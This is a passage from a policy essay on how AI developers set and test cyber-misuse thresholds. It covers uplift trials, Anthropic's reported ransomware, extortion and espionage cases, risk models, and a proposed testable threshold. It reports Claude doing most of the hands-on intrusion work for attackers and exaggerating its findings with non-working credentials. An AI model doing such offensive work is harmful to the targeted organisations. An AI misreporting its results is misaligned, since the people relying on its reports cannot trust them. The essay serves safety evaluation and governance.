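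Expert tasks also test skills in isolation, whereas an attacker has to combine them without getting caught. The simulated networks AISI used to test Mythos Preview required longer attacks, but they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Some of these obstacles are shrinking as agents take over more of the work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improves agents' performance by up to 59 percent. According to the paper, this requires no technical sophistication from the user, so a novice can pay for the extra computing as easily as an expert can.

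Researchers have to test novices to find out how much of a model's ability novices can use. AISI has done this in biology. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A similar trial of hacking could give novices a current agent and the expert tasks, then compare their results with those of the agent alone.

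A model that scores poorly on expert tasks could still help novices. The novices in RAND's trial gained most on the opening questions, so a model that could only explain the basics might get many of them started.

### Recorded misuse

Records of misuse describe real attackers and victims, but they have no control group. AI companies also see only the attackers who use their own models, and report only those they catch. A careful state agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in these records.

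Anthropic published two accounts of criminals in August 2025 and one of a state-linked espionage campaign that November.

| Case | Evidence of the attacker's skill | Claude's share of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, August 2025 | Seemed unable to build key parts without AI | Much of the software development | Offered packages to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 |
| Data extortionist, August 2025 | Unclear, but did work that would normally take a team | Help throughout, from finding targets to writing demands | At least 17 organisations affected |
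| Espionage group, November 2025 | Organised, and able to build a system for directing Claude | 80 to 90 percent, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 targets and a small number of successful intrusions |

The ransomware seller comes closest to the attacker a novice threshold describes, someone who uses a model to produce something they apparently could not have produced without it. But Anthropic had to infer the seller's skill largely from the seller's requests to Claude, and someone who asks for help with every step may be unable to do the work or may just want to save time.

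The extortion case is harder to classify. Claude clearly saved one attacker a lot of labour, but an experienced criminal might have been able to attack the same organisations without it, more slowly. If so, the uplift was in the number of attacks rather than the kind. That uplift might not count under a threshold about novices, but it could count under OpenAI's High threshold as the removal of a bottleneck.

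Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and approved important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. That share doesn't measure uplift, because the group might have been able to do all of the work itself. If so, Claude saved it time and staff but gave it no new abilities. Anthropic said the group relied mainly on widely available hacking tools, which is consistent with this possibility.

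Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work. The group had to check its claims, which would presumably be harder for a novice. An unreliable model may therefore help skilled attackers more than novices, even if a reliable one would help novices more.

Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned its November account. They objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same intruder. Some doubted that the attackers had got so much independent work out of a model that often frustrated legitimate users, and some suspected that the account was marketing. These doubts mainly concern how much Claude did. Anthropic also did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to confirm that the attackers were linked to China.

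The espionage group's method later spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. This doesn't show which class gained most, since a lone individual and a state agency could get very different results from the same method.

An attacker's earlier activity could partly replace the missing control group. Suppose investigators follow a criminal gang for two years and see its break-ins rise from three companies a month to twelve after it adopts an AI model. The increase would be evidence of uplift, although the gang might also have hired more people or switched to easier targets. To make such comparisons, AI companies would need to combine their usage records with security firms' records.

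### Risk models for separate classes of attacker

Another approach is to estimate the harm from each class of attacker separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, presents nine risk models for attackers from OC1 to OC5. The calculation resembles Anterola and colleagues' formula, but treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year as separate factors.

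They divide the chance of success into the stages of an attack. If every stage is necessary,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a stage, given success in the stages before it. This formula helps explain why the same model can benefit attackers so differently.

In a hypothetical attack with four stages, a beginner's chances of completing each stage are 90, 50, 10 and 50 percent, which gives an overall chance of 2.25 percent. A state agency's chances are 95, 90, 80 and 90 percent, or about 62 percent overall. A new model raises the chance of completing the third stage to 60 percent for the beginner and 90 percent for the agency. The beginner's overall chance rises sixfold, to 13.5 percent, while the agency's rises by an eighth, to about 69 percent.

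In SaferAI's baseline, attackers make no significant use of AI. The researchers compared this with two other scenarios, one in which attackers use the AI available in October 2025 and one in which they use a hypothetical model able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

| Class | Scenarios | Estimated risk with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
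| OC2 | Data theft; sale of stolen access | Higher in both |
| OC3 | Overloading websites; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies | Higher, except for large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small and large infrastructure | Higher in both |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

The largest increase was for amateurs and the state espionage scenario showed a decrease, but the researchers found no consistent pattern across the classes. This may be partly because the scenarios differ in more than the attacker. For example, OC1 commits email fraud and OC4 sabotages infrastructure, so the type of attack could explain a difference between them.

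The decrease for OC5 probably isn't a real benefit to defenders. The researchers attribute it partly to the expectation that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how the estimators expressed uncertainty. In an invented example of the second cause, a successful attack without AI has a 90 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage and a 10 percent chance of doing $50 million, so the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI raises the usual damage to $1.2 million, but forgets the rare disaster, would appear to predict that AI cuts the average by almost 80 percent.

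For eight of the nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give the estimates by answering as five imaginary cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its uplift estimates for implausible values. Human experts gave full estimates only for the ninth, ransomware against small companies. They expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts underestimate some classes more than others, even the order of the classes could be wrong.

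Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their models don't include improvements in defence. The method is still useful for thresholds because it makes assessors state their assumptions about each attacker.

### Why uplift to states is the hardest to measure

None of these methods works well for state programs. According to Murray and colleagues, nobody can realistically study uplift for OC5 attackers pursuing espionage targets. The people with the relevant skills work in secret, and their employers have little reason to let an AI company test them.

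Their tools are secret too, so assessors don't know how much a model would add to them. Suppose a model finds 20 zero-days in a popular phone. It adds two if a state agency already has 18 of them, and 20 if the agency has none. The agency won't disclose the flaws it has, because the manufacturer would then fix them.

A trial would also have to be very large, because strong attackers often succeed without help. If state teams completed an operation 80 percent of the time and a model raised this to 90 percent, researchers would need about 196 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $10 million per OC4 team, the trial would cost almost $4 billion.

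The success rate may be the wrong measure, because an agency that already gets into most of its targets might use a model to work faster, watch more targets or employ fewer specialists. Google's cost-based tests are better at detecting such savings, but outsiders can only guess what an espionage operation cost before AI.

Former government hackers could take part in trials, though their knowledge dates from when they left government and they may not be free to use all of it. Commercial security teams are easier to recruit, but they lack a state's private tools and intelligence. OpenAI's tests of Astra against a browser and an operating system show that a model can do work valuable to a state, but the tests did not compare the model's abilities with what a state can already do.

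Governments could make the comparison themselves. AISI already consults the NCSC when it builds its simulated networks, and a security agency could test a model and compare its abilities with those of the agency's own staff and tools. The agency could then tell the developer whether the model would give a state a significant advantage, without explaining why. The developer could act on the answer, but outside assessors could not check it.

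The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical threshold, as the forum lists it, is a partial exception because one of its conditions covers a model that "enables a well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out novel and effective strategies against hardened targets. "Enables" suggests that the attacker could not have done this before. Microsoft could test that with a commercial team whose tools and past results it can inspect. To test it for a state agency, Microsoft would have to know what the agency can already do.

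## One model judged under each wording

Assessors rarely know exactly how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. In the two invented cases below they do know, so any disagreement about a verdict comes from the wording of the threshold.

### Two invented models

The gang model speeds up ordinary ransomware attacks. Five criminals who would otherwise need eight weeks to break into a company with 300 employees, encrypt its files and demand payment can do it in one week with the model, which cuts the work from 1,600 hours to 200. The company installs software updates within a month but has nobody watching its network at night. The model writes deceptive emails, adapts published exploits and suggests what to try next, but it never finds a new flaw, and the criminals still run the attack. Experts hardly benefit, since a team that needs ten days without the model needs nine with it. When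 amateurs try the attack alone, 20 in 100 succeed with the model, compared with 2 in 100 without it, but none can disrupt anything like a power grid.

The agency model helps specialists find zero-days in fully updated phones and browsers and turn them into exploits. With it, a state agency's 200 specialists produce 40 working exploits a year instead of 20. The specialists have to steer it every day and throw away most of its suggestions. Novices can't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, so they gain nothing.

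In tests where each model works alone, the gang model solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median expert three hours, and the agency model solves half of those that would take six hours. All comparisons are with people who use no generative AI.

### The verdicts

The table treats automation as one example of how a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold or its Tier 2, and it treats the entries in Tier 2's column of examples as illustrations rather than requirements. If automation were required, both models would fall short of both thresholds, because people do part of the work. The rows for Anthropic use the summary of its compliance tiers.

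| Threshold | Gang model | Agency model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Depends on "bottlenecks" | Depends on "removes" |
| OpenAI, Critical | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Yes (clear) | Depends on "small organizations" |
| Google, 2024, amateurs | Depends on "severe" | No (clear) |
| Google, February 2025, tenfold cost cut | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| Google, current, harm at "severe scale" | Depends on "severe" | Impossible to reach |
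| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Yes (clear) | Depends on "known techniques" |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| METR's template, eight-hour tier | No (clear) | No (clear) |

Whether the gang model reaches High depends on whose bottlenecks the assessor considers, because the model helps small groups a great deal and experts hardly at all. The agency model eases one bottleneck, the specialists' time, but assessors could disagree about whether doubling the output counts as removing it.

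The gang model meets Tier 2, because a group of five is small and an eightfold gain is substantial on any sensible reading. Tier 2 is harder to apply to the agency model, because "small" describes an organisation's size, not its skill, and ten former government hackers who sell exploits for a living might also double their output.

The current Google threshold requires an estimate of harm. Suppose that the criminal group works 48 weeks a year and the gang model raises the group's attempts from 6 to 48 a year. If half the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, one group does $42 million of additional damage a year. It would take 24 such groups to cause "severe" harm if that means $1 billion, and nearly 4,800 if it means $200 billion. Google gives no figure, so the same model could be judged to meet the threshold or fall short of it.

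They could not even make the estimate for the agency model, because outsiders can't know how the agency will use its 20 additional exploits, and the agency may not have decided. It might store them, use them to read a foreign ministry's messages or use them to shut down a rival's ports. Storing them does no immediate damage, while shutting down ports might cost tens of billions of dollars. They still can't reach a verdict even though the example states the uplift, which would be hard to measure in reality.

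### Why most of the clear verdicts are negative

Eleven of the 18 verdicts are clear, but nine of those are "no". The "no" verdicts mostly come from conditions an assessor can check without much interpretation. Neither model works without people, so neither is Critical or in Anthropic's Tier 2. Neither model cuts costs tenfold or solves half of the eight-hour challenges.

The tenfold rule and METR's eight-hour tier both clearly exclude the gang model, but this may be a poor verdict, because the model lets every group that uses it attempt eight times as many attacks. If the group had needed four days instead of five, its labour costs would have fallen exactly tenfold, and the verdict might have depended on whether the attacks were "high-impact". METR's tier measures what a model does alone, so it was unlikely to detect help for people. METR acknowledges that its tiers don't cover every scenario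 and that a developer may need separate tiers for uplift to novices and to experts.

No wording gives a clear "yes" for the agency model, even though the model doubles a state's supply of working zero-day exploits. A likely explanation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which finds that its members' thresholds have converged on two dangers: help for people with little expertise and attacks that need no people at all. The agency model fits neither because it helps people who are already experts. The forum suggests that such attackers may gain less from AI in the short term and may care more about international norms. That is some reason to worry about them less, but it does little to justify a threshold that leaves them out by accident.

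### Whether vague attackers are the problem

One explanation for uncertain verdicts is that the labels for attackers are vague. If assessors can't say who counts as an "amateur" or a "small organization", they can't recruit the right people to test the threshold. A rival explanation is that removing the attacker from the threshold doesn't help, because assessors then have to argue about which targets are "hardened" or which harms are "severe".

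OpenAI and Google have each published a pair of wordings that can be roughly compared. OpenAI's Tier 2 is almost the same as its High threshold, but it adds an attacker and an amount of uplift. The verdict on the gang model is uncertain under High and clear under Tier 2. The verdict on the agency model is uncertain under both, though the dispute moves from the meaning of "removes" to the meaning of "small organizations". So even a vaguely described attacker can make a threshold easier to apply, as long as the case clearly falls inside or outside the description.

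Google's change went in the opposite direction. Its 2024 threshold named amateurs, and its current one names no attacker. The agency model clearly does not meet the 2024 threshold, but nobody can determine whether it meets the current one. For the gang model, the doubtful word is "severe" under both wordings. The threshold was therefore already vague about harm before Google removed the attacker, and the removal took away a fact that assessors could have checked. The rival explanation is right that thresholds without attackers are no clearer, but it is not quite accurate to say that the vagueness "moved".

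Some invented numbers show why fixing one term has a limited effect. Suppose that a threshold has four undefined terms and that two assessors have an 80 percent chance of reading any one of them in the same way. If the readings are independent, the chance that they agree on all four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Defining the attacker leaves three terms undefined and raises the chance that assessors read all the terms the same way to 51 percent. Defining three of the four terms raises it to 80 percent. These figures understate how often assessors would agree, because assessors with different readings can still reach the same verdict. But they suggest that defining only the attacker, and not "hardened", "substantial" and "severe", leaves most of the ambiguity in place.

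Other companies have shown that each part can be made more specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a threshold from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. One of its conditions is that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget, but doesn't put a number on the chance. Meta doesn't name an attacker in its first cyber threshold, but describes the target as a corporate network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. People could disagree about whether such a network is well defended, but a tester could build one.

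### The case for flexible wording

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's defence of qualitative thresholds, which the company says offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum argues more specifically that an ability that looks advanced today may soon be part of routine defence, because new security flaws appear and owners fix old ones. A threshold that described today's dangerous abilities in detail would then require expensive safeguards for harmless models.

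Precise tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The longest task in its narrow set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May 2026, the newest models failed too few tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon unless it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task.

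METR's template has a second cyber tier, for models that solve half of the challenges that would take a median expert 40 hours. AISI's set has no challenges nearly that long. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February, models would go from eight-hour to 40-hour tasks in about 11 months. A developer that adopted both tiers might have to replace its tests within a year, so the 40-hour challenges would have to be written and timed quickly.

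A fixed test can also lead assessors to ignore better evidence. If a model broke into a real company during development, it would be absurd to call it safe because it had failed a simulated attack. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, since one test is unlikely to be conclusive. It also points out that models may have seen a test's solutions in training. Publishing a pass mark could also lead a developer under commercial pressure to aim for a score just below it.

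The forum's comparison of threshold types suggests that a relevant threshold has to be somewhat vague. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest quantity to measure but a poor indicator of the model's danger. Estimates of risk are the most relevant and the hardest to make. Thresholds based on capabilities lie in between. Google's current cyber threshold combines a capability with an estimate of harm, so applying it involves much of the difficulty of estimating risk.

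These arguments are strongest for tests and baselines, which go out of date, and much weaker for definitions. A new model doesn't change the meaning of "severe" or of "a group of five people with $10,000". Google could state a dollar figure for severe harm and keep it for a decade while replacing its tests every few months.

### The case for fixing the terms in advance

The opposing view is that a threshold exists to bind the developer before it knows the test results. If the company can decide what "many" or "severe" means after testing a valuable model, the written threshold does little to constrain its decision.

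*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposal for mandatory testing before release, cites a 2022 US law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. The institute argues that such definitions determine whether anyone can enforce a rule.

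Independent reviewers make similar complaints about the companies' own documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) calls Google's misuse thresholds qualitative and notes that the framework omits the details of the analysis behind them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI team member, welcomes the new lower threshold for biological and similar weapons but objects that Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The review also finds that the framework relies on internal judgement and doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when Google's teams disagree.

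Google DeepMind says it "sharpened" the definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. That may be a fair description of its aim, since expected harm is closer to what people care about than a cost ratio is. But under the sharpened wording we can't tell whether either invented model reaches the threshold, as we clearly can under the tenfold rule.

METR's tiers are numerical but still imprecise, because they specify a success rate and a task length but no computing budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a test by Lyptus Research in which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens, solved half of the tasks that took experts about three hours. With 50 times as many tokens, they might well have solved much longer tasks. Two assessors using different budgets could therefore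 both follow the text of METR's tier and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Precise wording also achieves little if the response is vague. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying how sure it must be that they work. He points out that the same instruction would be adequate for any dangerous ability. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that, under the proposal it reviewed, a developer could release a model if the government's testers missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would then have little effect, however clear its rules.

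Companies' views on outside enforcement have moved somewhat. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it wanted legal standards to stay flexible so that they could follow best practice. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for four kinds of risk, including offensive cyber operations, publish the findings and answer to a government agency able to act on them. The two positions are compatible, but an agency that acts on test results will need to know which results cross a threshold. It would have trouble enforcing a threshold if the developer decides case by case what it means.

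The best compromise is probably to put the definitions in the framework and the tests in a dated annex. METR's template already has developers repeat the full assessment of their best public models at least every six months in most cases, and they could revise the annex at the same time. To keep a revision from lowering the standard unnoticed, the developer could run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both results.

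### A testable version of High

OpenAI's High threshold is worth rewriting because its wording doesn't make clear whether either invented model meets it. The version below covers models that help people. OpenAI could keep separate conditions for models that act alone.

> Five-person teams try to encrypt the test company's main file servers within ten working days. A model reaches High if the share of teams that succeed rises by more than 20 percentage points when they use the model.

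A dated annex would define the terms:

- Each team member has one to three years of paid IT work and no professional hacking experience. The team has $10,000 for tools and services.
- The test company has a replica network of 300 computers. It installs updates within 14 days, requires a second proof of identity at login and employs two analysts who watch for intruders in office hours.
- Forty teams use the model with its refusals removed and up to $5,000 of computing each. Forty others use a search engine and free hacking tools, without generative AI. Researchers assign the teams at random.
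- The result is the difference in success rates, with a 95 percent interval. If the whole interval is above 20 points, the model is High. If only part of it is, the developer applies the same safeguards as a precaution.

Suppose 4 of the 40 teams succeed without the gang model and 24 succeed with it. The gain is 50 points, with an interval from about 32 to 68, so the model is High. If only 10 teams succeed with it, the gain is 15 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 31. The developer then has to add the safeguards but cannot say that the model is High. If only 5 succeed with it, the upper end of the interval is about 16 points, and the developer can release the model without the safeguards.

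The last rule turns "cannot rule out" into a calculation. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for a large trial, since a small one is likely to produce an interval wide enough to include 20 points.

The rewriting excludes the agency model completely, because teams without hacking experience gain nothing from that model. A second threshold based on expert teams could cover commercial exploit developers, but those teams would still only approximate a state agency.

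It also covers only one kind of target. A model might be excellent at attacking old hospital equipment but mediocre against the test company's office network. OpenAI's present wording lets an assessor consider the model's skill against hospital equipment, while the rewritten threshold would exclude it until someone revised the annex. Adding more test companies would help, but each would need another 80 teams.

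At $15,000 per person per month, paying 400 people for the two-week trial would cost about $3 million, and recruiting them would take much longer than running the test. OpenAI could run fewer trials by comparing each new model with a reference model, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Only a model that clearly beat the last one tested would need a new trial. This would bring back the weakness of automated tests, because a model could become much better at teaching beginners without improving its own scores.

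Finally, the 20-point threshold is arbitrary. A gain of 19 points is not importantly different from one of 21, and the developer's experts might have good reasons to fear a model that falls just short. They could call that model High under the present wording, whereas the new wording would still let them recommend safeguards, but only openly, as an exception to a result everyone could see.
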